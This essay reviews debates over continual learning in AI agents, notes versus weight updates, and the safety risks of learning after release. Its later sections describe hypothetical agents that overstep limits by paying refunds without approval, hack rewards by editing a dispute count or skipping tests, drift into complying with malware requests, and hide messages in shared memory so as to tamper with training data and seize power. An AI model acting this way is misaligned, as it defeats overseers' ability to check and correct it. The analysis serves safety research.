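HunterJay describes the loop as a sketch and had not tested it, but several research groups have built systems that resemble parts of it. *Enhancing Software Engineering Through Closed-Loop Memory Optimization* (2026) trains a separate model to write notes for a software agent. The note-writer first learns from examples of good notes. Its reward then depends on how much better the agent does with its notes than with none, so redundant notes earn nothing and harmful ones are penalized. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) also starts with imitation, in this case of a stronger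 model, because reinforcement learning alone wastes many attempts on badly formatted output. The student model builds on memory banks that it wrote itself, so it learns to work from memory that contains its own earlier omissions.

*MAGE* (2026) instead rewards improvement. The agent plays several episodes of the same task and writes a reflection after each. Its reward for episode $n$ is that episode's score minus the previous episode's score. Apart from discounting, these differences add up to the score on the final episode, so the agent can use early attempts to explore without losing reward if they go badly.

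Models need help of this kind. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, found that when an agent wrote its own lessons, the same procedure could produce a set that helped it or a set that left it up to 69.6 points worse than having no lessons. Their remedy, which requires no training, is to include each block of lessons at random in practice tasks, compare success with and without it, and keep the blocks that help. The billing company could do this if it had enough practice tasks with a clear test of success.

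### The advantages of text

Part of the case for notes is that people can control them. *Continual Learning in Token Space* (Letta, 2025) makes this argument and proposes improving the context while leaving the weights alone. Letta sells memory software for agents, so it has a commercial reason to make the argument. People can read and correct the notes, and they can restore an earlier version of the file if a new lesson makes the agent worse, whereas storing a complete copy of a large model's weights after every lesson would be impractical.

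Notes can also record more detailed feedback. When the finance team explains that a refund was wrong because the customer had already received a credit, the agent can write down the reason. Reinforcement learning would usually reduce the explanation to a single score.

Privacy is another advantage. A developer that trained one shared model on every customer's work would risk leaking one company's information to another. Under HunterJay's proposal, the billing company's data stays in its own files, and nobody has to train a model on it.

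Anthropic sells a version of this. According to *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can export an agent's memories, roll them back, remove content from their history and see which session each memory came from. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a later feature called dreaming, which reviews past sessions on a schedule and reorganises the notes. A person can choose to approve the changes first. In its announcement, Anthropic credits memory with a 97% drop in first-pass errors at the Japanese company Rakuten, but it doesn't describe the tasks or how Rakuten counted the errors.

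The training loop could weaken some of these advantages. A penalty for length rewards dense notes, and HunterJay accepts that models might drift towards a shorthand that people find hard to read. In a second essay, from June 2026, Letta predicts that future agents will write memories in new languages and with extreme compression, in ways "that go beyond human comprehension". The company could still delete such a file, but its staff could no longer check it. A developer could also reward readability, but the notes would then probably be longer.

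The experience with MemCollab suggests that carrying notes over to a new model is also harder than copying a file. Letta concedes in its second essay that memories written by today's general-purpose models often fail to change behaviour consistently. It says that some become generic and lose detail after repeated rewriting, while others are too specific to be useful elsewhere. Repeated rewriting is a particular problem for the 50-day budget, which relies on each new model compressing what the last one left. Letta's answer is to train specialised memory models, with a reward much like HunterJay's. It also expects agents to move some of their notes into weights eventually, because long contexts take a lot of compute to process.

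### Skills that nobody can write down

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, had already given the best-known objection to relying on notes. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student would learn the instrument this way, however good the notes became. Patel argues that this is the only way users can teach a language model. He had also seen Claude Code undo an optimisation he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left after compaction omitted the reason for the change.

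The second complaint is about a bad note, and better training might fix it. The saxophone example raises a more serious difficulty, because some skills come only with practice. Vladimir Nesov used chess to make this point in the comments on *Prosaic Continual Learning*. A model can learn the rules of chess from text in its context window, but Nesov argued that it cannot go on to match the best human players with a similar amount of experience. The same would apply to fluency in a new theory that a team develops during a project. An agent with notes on the theory can look things up, much as it might search the web, but it does so with the skills it already has, and Nesov wants learning that produces new ones.

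HunterJay replied that models can improve at a game through notes. Given the rules of an invented game and a few examples, Claude can play it, though not well. If it writes down its mistakes and the reasons for them, a fresh copy that reads the notes should play better, and a more capable model would write more useful notes. Nesov didn't dispute that models can learn to play somewhat, but his standard was mastery, and he saw no sign that larger models were on course to reach it through context alone. He accepted that the information a model holds about its context could in principle encode a deep skill, but said there was no method for training models to build one there.

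The evidence from games partly supports each of them. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) found that language agents often produce plausible reflections on strategy but struggle to turn them into lasting changes in how they play. This is evidence against the idea that writing down a mistake is enough to correct it. But training on whether later attempts improve, as in HunterJay's loop, targets this weakness. Even when people have managed to write a skill down, text may not be the best way to store it. *LatentSkill* (2026) converted written instructions into small sets of extra weights, and its agents did better with these than with the same instructions in the prompt.

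In another reply, HunterJay argues that people need practice because they can hold only about ten things in mind at once, so an expert has to build knowledge into long-term memory to use it quickly. A model with a million tokens in its context, which it reads thousands of times faster than a person, may be able to skip that step. This is a reasonable answer for facts and procedures, but it is less convincing for learning the saxophone, where more working memory would not help the student much.

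HunterJay relies on notes for what is particular to one job, and on each new model for greater general ability to reason and act. If a model plays chess badly, its developer can train the next one on chess. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that a network with frozen weights could not stand in for a learner whose weights keep changing. HunterJay's plan does let the weights change, however, every couple of months and at the developer's expense. HunterJay argues that if new models came out every day or every hour, the result would be hard to distinguish from continual learning.

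This answer is incomplete because, as Nesov pointed out, developers don't train new models on users' contexts. A new release therefore has the skills its developer thought to teach, but not those it would have learned from a particular job. One commenter suggested publishing documentation where AI companies will collect it for training. That might work for an open project, but the billing company can hardly publish its code and its customers' complaints.

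The objection therefore applies most strongly to skills that are both specific to one workplace and impossible to write down. There may be fewer of these than human experience suggests. An engineer might struggle to explain her feel for which parts of the billing system break together, but an agent that logged every fault could count how often each pair of modules failed together and save the results. A sense of which complaints matter most to the finance team would be much harder to put in a file. Over months, Patel's human video editors have built up a similar sense of what his audience likes. When Patel asked Amodei how long it would be before an AI with six months on the job matched such an editor, Amodei guessed one to three years.

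## The view that an agent's weights must keep changing

Many researchers think that notes will not be enough and that an agent must keep learning after release, but their reasons differ. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, believes that a model can gain new understanding only if its weights change. A group of reinforcement learning researchers points out that the world an agent works in keeps changing. David Silver, Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever expect important new abilities to come from an agent's own experience. These arguments are independent, and only Byrnes's is specifically about weights.

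### Imitating a learner

Byrnes distinguishes information from knowledge. In one of his examples, a man called Grog gets a database of 1,000 textbooks. Grog now has all the information he needs about optics and lasers, but he would have to study for years to understand it. In Byrnes's view, a model's context window holds information, while its knowledge is in its weights.

His main example is a deep Q network, a program that learns a video game by trial and error. The network predicts how many points each possible move will eventually bring. Suppose a move $a$ in situation $s$ earns $r$ points and leads to situation $s'$. The training program then computes the error in the prediction:

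$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s', a') - Q_\theta(s, a)$$

Here $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the network's prediction, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. The program adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error, then goes on to the next move.

Byrnes imagines such a network learning the game Breakout over a million steps, starting from random play. A developer trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the first network's moves, then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play on in the first network's place. Over the next ten million moves, the original network would have kept changing its weights and might have found new strategies. Byrnes thinks the transformer would not find them, even with a context window that held all ten million moves, because it would have to work out from the context what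 millions of weight changes would have produced. He accepts that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this. In practice, he argues, the only way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out, and that a system that does so is running the learning algorithm itself.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to Amodei's phrase for future AI, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagines sealing the data center for the equivalent of 100 years, with no new training data or human help. Human geniuses in that position would found new sciences, just as humanity invented language and mathematics without anyone supplying the answers. Byrnes thinks models with frozen weights could not, however long their context windows. He allows that they might match the humans for a minute, because people learn very little in a minute. The billing agent's three months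 fall between these two cases.

The claim in Byrnes's title, that you can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn, covers only imitation learning. It doesn't settle much about today's leading models, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning. When a reader raised this, Byrnes admitted that he had been "a bit sloppy" and listed several further beliefs. He thinks reinforcement learning can't teach a frozen model to learn continually either, and that a model can't use a set of connected new concepts fluently unless they are in its weights. He also thinks a closed group of language models could not invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. If he is right about this last point, continual learning would need a different kind of learning algorithm, not just updates to a language model's weights.

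Researchers at DeepMind had tried something close to the Breakout example in 2022, with a method called algorithm distillation. They saved the full training histories of a reinforcement learning program on many tasks, and trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Play improves over the course of a history, so the transformer should need to learn how improvement works to predict well. But a commenter on *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* observed that the model can learn only from experience inside its context window, which held the last few episodes, and that this is enough only for extremely simple tasks.

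Byrnes has a more basic objection. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game opponent, and then beats it themselves on their second try, has learned how to beat that opponent, not how to learn. As a test, he suggests cutting off the training histories before the teacher reaches its best play and seeing whether the student overtakes the teacher. He had not seen a convincing result of this kind. One commenter offered a small counterexample, a recurrent network that imitated a strategy for choosing between slot machines. It had trained on runs of 50 steps and kept learning until step 100. But that strategy only needs a running count of plays and winnings for each machine, so it is much simpler than learning Breakout over ten million moves.

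### A textbook in the context window

Another of Byrnes's thought experiments is closer to office work. A developer gives a model a giant textbook on a science unlike anything in its training data, but does not change the model's weights. Byrnes is sure that the model could not understand the science well enough to criticise or build on it.

In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes made the test more specific. A new model would be trained on data with everything about linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it would fail on hard questions that the books don't answer directly, because each concept depends on others. A student has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. A transformer computes each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, and Byrnes argues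 that there are too few layers to build all these concepts from nothing. The weights don't change between tokens, so the model has to start again each time. A human student's brain changes as she reads, so she can later understand pages that she couldn't at first.

His critics replied that models write notes to themselves as they reason. Information can't travel from a later layer to an earlier one within a single pass, but each token the model writes is fed back into the first layer. With $L$ layers and $T$ tokens, a chain of reasoning can be about $L \times T$ steps long instead of $L$. The model might work out that a matrix describes a way of transforming space, write this down, and start from there in the next pass. Byrnes answered that the textbook already contains such sentences, so a model that can't understand the textbook in one pass won't understand its own notes either.

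One critic thought reinforcement learning could solve this. Training could reward a model for writing explanations suited to its own early layers, trying several, and noticing when one hasn't helped. As training tasks get longer, a model that learns during the task should also score better than one that doesn't. The critic conceded that current models are bad at this kind of learning and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it.

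This reply seems to defeat the claim that the number of layers sets a hard limit, because writing removes that limit. Whether training can produce such explanations is an open question, and Byrnes himself said that nobody had run the linear algebra experiment. His evidence is indirect. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, which would be odd if models could easily pick up new concepts from their context. He also cited mathematicians who had not seen models invent useful new concepts, although this was before AI systems proved several famous conjectures later in 2026. And he thinks it is widely agreed that models fail more often in unusual private codebases with many connected parts. The billing system fits that description, but Amodei remarked that unfamiliarity with the code was not a main complaint about Claude Code, which is somewhat at odds with Byrnes's claim.

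Byrnes doesn't think success on long software tasks counts against his argument. A critic suggested that the same argument, made ten years earlier, would have ruled out models that do eight hours of expert programming. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about 100 years of reading day and night, could do METR's eight-hour tasks by recombining what they already knew, without learning anything new.

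If Byrnes is right about the textbook, work that creates or depends on truly new concepts needs changes to the weights, but most jobs may not. The old billing module that stores amounts in euros is new to the agent, but the agent already knows what euros and modules are, so it should be able to understand a note about the module. One of Byrnes's critics similarly argued that AI research can still make a lot of progress with well-developed ideas from statistics and computer science. Another had long agreed with Byrnes that context alone was not enough, but found that this belief had made his predictions worse. He now leaned towards thinking occasional fine-tuning would be enough.

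### A world that keeps changing

Even a billing agent that understood everything in September would be partly out of date by November. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) build a general argument on this in *Position*. They use "train-then-fix" to mean freezing an agent and retraining it only when its performance has dropped too far.

They give four reasons why an agent's situation changes after release:

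- The agent's own actions change it. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content alters what its users like. If the billing agent approves refunds quickly, more customers may ask for them.
- Outside conditions change, through the seasons, new regulations or worn-out hardware.
- People change their goals. The finance team might care most about speed in September and about a clean audit in November.
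- Situations arise that never occurred in training, including rare disasters that the agent had treated as impossible.

None of this would matter to an agent that already had the best possible response to every situation. A checkers program has solved its game completely, and more learning could not improve its win rate. Most real environments are too complicated for any agent to represent fully, a claim that researchers call the big world hypothesis. Behdin and colleagues describe learning as a search through the policies (ways of behaving) that an agent can represent. Its learning rule is a function

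$$\sigma : \mathcal{H} \to \Delta(\Pi)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of possible histories, $\Pi$ is the set of policies available to the agent, and $\Delta(\Pi)$ is the set of probability distributions over them. Given everything that has happened so far, the rule determines which policy the agent uses next. By a definition they take from earlier work, a problem calls for continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop this search.

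Their small example is a network with only 64 weights. If training gradually shrinks the adjustments to zero, the network settles permanently on one set of weights. That works if one setting is the best response to everything, but 64 numbers can't capture much of the world. A limited network does better if it keeps adjusting to the part of the world it is currently dealing with. Earlier research found that this can be true even when the environment never changes, provided the agent sees only part of it at a time.

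Behdin and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a simulated pendulum. The agent has to swing a rod upright and keep it there by applying force at the hinge. It learns throughout a run of 250,000 steps, and every 30,000 steps the researchers save a copy that stops learning. With an ordinary pendulum, the later frozen copies do as well as the agent that keeps learning. In a second version, rust builds up in the hinge. The frozen copies never learned to push hard enough against the extra friction, so their performance falls, while the learning agent's stays close to the best possible. The researchers saw the same trend over 30 runs. The experiment shows that freezing an agent can make it perform worse, but the researchers chose how fast the hinge rusted, and a real job might change much more slowly.

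They also describe two commercial systems that keep learning. Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor can retrain and release it in as little as an hour and a half. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. At Lyft, a ride-hailing company, a learning program matches drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver to another part of the city, which changes the options for the next match. Lyft estimated that the program added more than $30 million a year in revenue.

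Both systems suit this kind of learning unusually well because feedback arrives quickly. Programmers accept or reject a suggestion almost immediately, and Lyft soon knows whether a ride took place. But a mistake in the billing code might not come to light for weeks. These figures also don't measure how much worse the systems would have done with weekly retraining, and we need that comparison to decide how often an agent has to learn.

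Behdin and colleagues accept that regular retraining can count as continual learning. Their objection is that people usually decide when to do it, and performance falls in the meantime. They would prefer an agent that decides for itself when and how to update. But how much the wait costs depends on how quickly the world changes. Suppose that for each day since the last update, the billing agent's out-of-date knowledge costs another $d$ euros per day, and that an update costs $c$ euros. With an update every $T$ days, the average daily cost is

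$$\frac{dT}{2} + \frac{c}{T}$$

which is lowest when $T = \sqrt{2c/d}$. If $d$ is 10 euros and retraining costs 2,000 euros, the company should retrain every 20 days. If the world changed four times as fast, it should retrain every 10 days. Writing a note that costs five euros of someone's time would be worth doing every day. So if a note can hold the new information, such as a changed tax rate, it is a much cheaper way to keep up than training.

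Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025) also want models that keep learning, but they reach a compatible conclusion in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*. They put the cost at tens of millions of dollars for training a model on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They want developers to continue both pretraining and fine-tuning, but expect these updates to be fairly infrequent. They expect fast adaptation to come from groups of models and agents that a system can recombine as needed.

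If the argument from a changing world succeeds, it proves that a limited agent should keep learning as long as it gets useful feedback, but not that the learning has to be in the weights. A rule that turns histories into policies could work by writing notes, and Behdin and colleagues grant that learning in the context window might qualify in principle. They leave open whether a finite window leaves the agent enough room to explore new approaches and to work out which past action caused a result. They also limit their claim to agents that receive a reward signal people can trust. Passing tests would not always be such a signal for the billing agent, since GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes passed METR's tests by finding the answers.

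### Experience as the source of new ability

An agent that keeps up with every change in its world may still be limited to what people can already teach it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, want agents to get past this limit. They argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human-written data that could still improve a strong model, and that this data doesn't contain theorems and technologies that people haven't yet discovered. A model trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago might have approached physics through Newton's mechanics. To get beyond Newton, people had to run experiments and revise their ideas when the results disagreed.

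Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving mathematical statements. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. This let it explore mathematics that the human proofs did not cover.

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn from streams of experience lasting months or years. They also want rewards to measure the consequences of an agent's actions, and they call these grounded rewards. At present, a human expert often judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so training doesn't reward a model for finding a strategy that the expert would underrate. Someone who eats a cake can judge the recipe better than an expert who only reads it. For the billing agent, a grounded reward might be based on the number of invoices that customers dispute.

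An agent rewarded only for reducing the number of disputed invoices might stop sending invoices. Silver and Sutton suggest using a second network to choose and combine signals into a reward that suits the user's request. This network would change when the user is dissatisfied. They expect this to let people correct many badly chosen rewards, but they don't promise perfect alignment.

Experience seems to be a powerful source of new abilities, but an agent can get it before release. AlphaProof got its experience from a proof checker, which a developer can run for as long as it likes before releasing a system. AI companies have put much more effort into this kind of training since reasoning models appeared. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that an agent can adapt "by any means", including within its context. Their argument therefore supports training agents on the consequences of their actions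 as well as on human examples. It supports learning after release only where the developer can't reproduce those consequences in advance, as with complaints from one company's customers.

Such consequences can also be slow to arrive. If the company counted disputed invoices once a month, the billing agent would have only three scores to learn from during its job. Sutskever, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, discussed this problem with Patel in a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing until it has finished a task and received a score. A value function gives an earlier signal by estimating how well the task is going while it is still under way. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game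 ends. Sutskever thinks people have very good value functions. A teenager learning to drive can tell at once how badly she is driving, and needs only about ten hours of practice.

Sutskever believes that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and solves every known problem, and another who does well after 100 hours. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that today's models are like the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

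This leads Sutskever to a different idea of what a company should release. He said that humans have basic skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and rely on continual learning for the rest. He imagined releasing something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", which could then learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include learning by trial and error. Patel suggested that this would be a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever agreed.

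Patel added that copies of one model could learn many jobs at once and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do. The result might be superintelligent in practice, even if no AI had improved its own learning algorithm. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible, but found its speed hard to predict. Copies can already share notes, but to share skills they can't write down, they would probably have to combine changes to their weights, with the usual risks of overwriting earlier learning and leaking customer data.

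Sutskever did not explain how to build such a learner. He said he had opinions about the machine learning principle involved but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. His main evidence that such learning is possible is that people do it, though he acknowledged that human neurons might do more computing than researchers think. He also did not say where the learner would store what it learned, so a model with frozen weights that could master a job from ten hours of experience in its context window would also fit his description. His proposal implies that testing before release would cover only the model that has not yet learned the job. Silver and Sutton warn that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people fewer opportunities to step in, whereas a hospital can supervise a trainee doctor for years.

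## The view that learning after release must be limited to stay safe

Because tests before release can't cover what an agent learns later, some researchers think developers should limit how it can learn after release, even if it would do better work without the limits. This view is about safety, so people who hold it can disagree about how much learning long tasks require. Someone who agrees with HunterJay that notes are enough would expect the limits to do little harm to an agent's work, while someone who agrees with Byrnes would expect them to rule out work that depends on new concepts.

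### Safety work on a model that stays the same

Developers do most of their safety work after pretraining. They train the model for alignment, freeze its weights, and then test that fixed version for safety before release. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani, Arike and colleagues (2026) call this a last-mover advantage, because no later training can undo the safety measures. They expect the advantage to disappear if agents keep learning after release.

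The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) looks at the problem from the position of a government institute that tests AI. The institute receives a model $M$, tests it, and reports on its abilities and risks. The report is useful because the public gets the same $M$. If the model learns from its users, they soon have $M'$ and then $M''$, which nobody has tested. In the notation from earlier, the institute tests $\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c)$ on contexts $c$ that it chose. After $t$ days of work, a customer has

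$$\pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid c, m_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after any retraining and $m_t$ for whatever the agent has saved in memory.

The article's example is a coding assistant called CodeBot, which refuses to write malware when testers ask. After release, some users push back on its refusals by saying they are security professionals, and most are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from how satisfied its users are, it learns that giving in usually satisfies them. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, although nobody set out to attack it. Suppose 98 of every 100 people who push back are honest. The other two are also satisfied when CodeBot writes their malware, so their feedback never shows that it made a mistake.

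In the 2025 keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (slides updated February 2026), Chan also argues that safety tests and reinforcement learning from human feedback are too expensive to repeat every time a model changes. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company runs its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

Further training could also make a safeguard fail without removing it. Samuel Knoche (2026), in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, points out that alignment training teaches behaviour in terms of the concepts a model has at the time. If the model's concept of deception or harm later shifts, it may comply with a request it would once have refused, because it no longer classes the request as harmful.

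These writers disagree about which kinds of learning cause the problem. The Oxford article covers only changes to weights, and treats memory as much safer because people can delete a document. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi et al., 2026) also includes in-context learning and memory features, which are already widely used. Under this broader definition, the billing agent with three months of notes already differs from the system its developer tested. Even with frequent retraining, developers can still test each version after training and before release. Cursor does this with Composer, although a five-hour cycle leaves no time for a long safety evaluation.

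Subramani and colleagues describe three ways learning could cause value drift, a change in an agent's goals or standards of conduct. The agent might train on whatever its job rewards, it might reflect on its goals and save the conclusions, or copies of it might pass values to one another through shared memory.

### Training on whatever the job rewards

Before release, a developer can choose what a model trains on, removing tasks that reward dishonesty and mixing in examples of good conduct. An agent that keeps training after release learns from whatever its work contains. Subramani and colleagues compare this to an extra phase of training whose only aim is success at the job.

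Some jobs reward bad behaviour. Subramani and colleagues note that people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople can get better at manipulating others. If the billing company rewarded its agent for reducing open complaints, the agent might learn to write replies that discourage customers from complaining again. In a 2026 experiment that Subramani and colleagues cite, Wang and colleagues trained a learning agent for a questionable purpose, which was to help a simulated student do homework without obvious signs of AI use.

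A harmful habit might also spread beyond the job in which the agent learned it. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The training data doesn't have to look bad. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who studies how models generalise, described training a model on harmless facts about a person, such as a favourite composer. The facts fit Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. According to Qureshi, the data would have passed a very thorough safety audit.

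Researchers have repeatedly observed that further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour. Chan cites a finding that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can have this effect, and a case in which a small amount of web text turned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b back into something like a model that had only been through pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that some training examples cause much more of this damage than others. But in these experiments people picked the data and ran the training, so the results show that such side effects occur but give little evidence of how often three months of billing work would produce them. Subramani and colleagues only call it plausible that several real jobs would reward misaligned behaviour.

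One commenter on their post thought they should have included wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal instead of earning the reward. The commenter considered this likely in agents that learn continually, because current models already cheat in other ways to get high scores. Suppose the billing agent's training reward depends on a count of disputed invoices, stored in a database the agent can edit. Altering the count would give a frozen agent one false score, but an agent whose weights changed in response to that score would also become more likely to alter the count again.

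The authors agreed that they should have mentioned wireheading, but thought it less central than their other concerns. A model could hijack its reward during ordinary training before release, and a developer could let an agent learn continually without giving it access to its reward. They accepted that continual learning makes wireheading more likely, since a developer might give the agent control of its reward, or the agent might learn enough about the reward mechanism to take control of it.

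### Reflection that the agent saves

Suppose the finance team tells the billing agent to leave an overcharge uncorrected until the end of the quarter. The agent was trained to follow instructions and to treat customers honestly, and here it can't fully do both. It concludes that the company's rules all exist to make sure customers pay the right amount, and it saves this in its notes. A week later, in a new session, the agent reads the note and pays a refund without asking for approval, because the customer was clearly owed the money.

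Richard Ngo uses the term *value systematization* for a process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His main example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but end up caring mainly about total welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and overrides others. The results can be good, such as greater concern for animals, or terrible, as when someone concludes that killing everyone would be justified because it would end suffering.

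Subramani and colleagues argue that agents will reflect on their goals because reflection is useful. An agent on a long task has to ask whether a subgoal, such as rewriting an old module, is worth pursuing. They list several things that might lead it to ask the same about its main goals:

- Its goals conflict, as honesty and obedience do in the billing example.
- Its developer encourages reflection. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine the values in the document and come to endorse them as its own.
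- It faces a situation in which people have no clear preferences, so it has to work out what they would want.
- It changes its mind about what exists. The philosopher Derek Parfit decided that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, and concluded that people can't coherently care a great deal about their own future welfare and not at all about anyone else's. A model that valued conscious experience and then decided that consciousness was an illusion would have to find something else to value, or might decide that nothing has value.

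Seth Herd, one of the group, had made a related argument in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), that a new belief can change how someone acts even when their values stay the same. A child who finds out that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without caring more about animals than before. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people.

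What continual learning adds is that the agent can save such a conclusion and act on it for months.

Most of this is argument, and the most doubtful step is the one from questioning subgoals to questioning main goals. Subramani and colleagues say that several other researchers disagree with them about it. In a later post, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, they take seriously the objections that agents may reflect only on strategies and that good alignment training may give a model values that survive reflection largely unchanged. One experiment they propose is to train a model to pursue different goals in different contexts and then put it in a situation that activates all of them.

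Herd found a few early, anecdotal signs in current models. Some ChatGPT conversations produced a persona called Nova that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and people speculated that this was connected with ChatGPT's memory feature. Models in long conversations with each other reportedly plotted a revolution. Herd had not read deeply about these cases or tried to reproduce them. If the reports are right, a long context can greatly change what a model writes, but none of them is a clear case of a model reasoning its way from many values to one.

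### Values that spread between copies

The billing company might run thousands of sessions that share one memory bank. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worries about what happens if one session writes something harmful there. In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), Mallen imagines an AI that sometimes notices it dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it leaves a note, in a form that people can't read, urging future sessions to improve AI welfare. As more sessions read the note and add to it, the concern might become strong enough to motivate the AI to take power over the company, for example by secretly tampering with the training data for future models.

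A shared memory can turn a rare tendency into a common one. Suppose one session in 10,000 would write such a note, and the company runs 10,000 sessions a day. The chance that at least one writes it on the first day is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

and every later session can read it. A tester who ran 1,000 sessions before release would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it happen even once. The tester would also start with an empty memory bank. Mallen thinks developers could build large artificial memory banks for testing, but could not easily reproduce the long chain of events by which notes accumulate in a real one.

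Mallen also argues that the values most likely to spread are among the more dangerous ones. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to write down its values so that later sessions share them, while an agent that only wants to finish its task has little reason to influence later sessions.

Subramani and colleagues point to an indirect kind of spread that people have already observed. Adele Lopez has described "spiral personas", characters that chatbots adopt in long conversations. Chatbots with these personas have persuaded users to start new chats with the same persona and to post prompts online that help others do so. People had to carry the text from one chat to the next, but agents with shared memory could spread it without them. Coding agents that share one CLAUDE.md file already have a simple form of shared memory. But Mallen called the risk "currently speculative" in May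 2025, with no clear example of misaligned values spreading through an agent's memory.

A commenter on Mallen's post doubted that notes would spread power-seeking values unless training had already produced them, arguing that choosing between text notes is a weaker and more benign kind of selection than reinforcement learning. The commenter also argued that notes that help immediately should be favored over notes that serve a long-term plan. The commenter expected memory to spread faults that models already have, such as careless work and cheating on tests. In the billing job, a note might explain how to skip a failing invoice test.

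Mallen replied that a deployed agent has a reason to protect its goals that it mostly lacks in training. Almost nothing a model does in a training exercise affects the world after the exercise ends, but a deployed agent's project continues, and an agent that cares about the project would want its later versions to care about it too. The commenter granted that long-term thinking comes more naturally in deployment, but thought it would be very hard, even with a deliberate search, to find text that would turn Claude or GPT into a schemer without changing the weights. Mallen agreed that good training lowers the risk but disagreed about how much. Both arguments rest mainly on guesses about how models would think. The commenter's case seems stronger for the text notes that agents use today, and the commenter accepted that other kinds of memory might be worse.

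The three kinds of drift could also build on one another. An agent might pick up a bad goal from its job, turn it into a general principle by reflecting on it, and then write the principle into a memory bank that thousands of other sessions read.

### Bounded and legible updates

Subramani and colleagues think the risks of learning after release are much more severe when an agent's updates are unbounded and inscrutable than when they are bounded and legible. They treat boundedness and legibility as matters of degree.

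A bounded update can't take a system further than a set distance from the version its developer tested. The limit has to apply to the total change rather than to each update. Suppose CodeBot refused 95% of malware requests in testing, and its developer allowed each daily update to lower that rate by up to half a percentage point. After 90 days, CodeBot could be refusing only 50%. If the developer instead required every version to stay within two points of the tested one, CodeBot would always refuse at least 93%. The Oxford article proposes drift bounds of this second kind, with new tests whenever a system exceeds them, but says nobody has fully developed the idea. A developer also has to decide what to measure, and CodeBot could stay within two points on malware while changing in another way nobody had thought to check.

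A legible update is one people can read and check. If the billing agent writes in a text file that refunds no longer need approval, a person or a monitoring program can notice the line and delete it. The company may not discover the same change in the agent's weights until it has lost the money. The Oxford article compares removing a harmful pattern from weights to brain surgery, and says researchers don't know how to do it reliably.

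Notes do well on both counts. Deleting the notes of an agent with frozen weights undoes the drift, because it restores the version that the developer tested. But storing memories as text doesn't guarantee either property. One false sentence about refunds could change an agent's conduct a great deal, and Letta expects agents to compress their memories into languages that people can't follow. Mallen warns that agents might easily hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Text files are also easy to copy, so an agent whose whole personality is in a few files could use them to start another agent without stealing any weights. Subramani and colleagues still worry more about shared memory that nobody can read.

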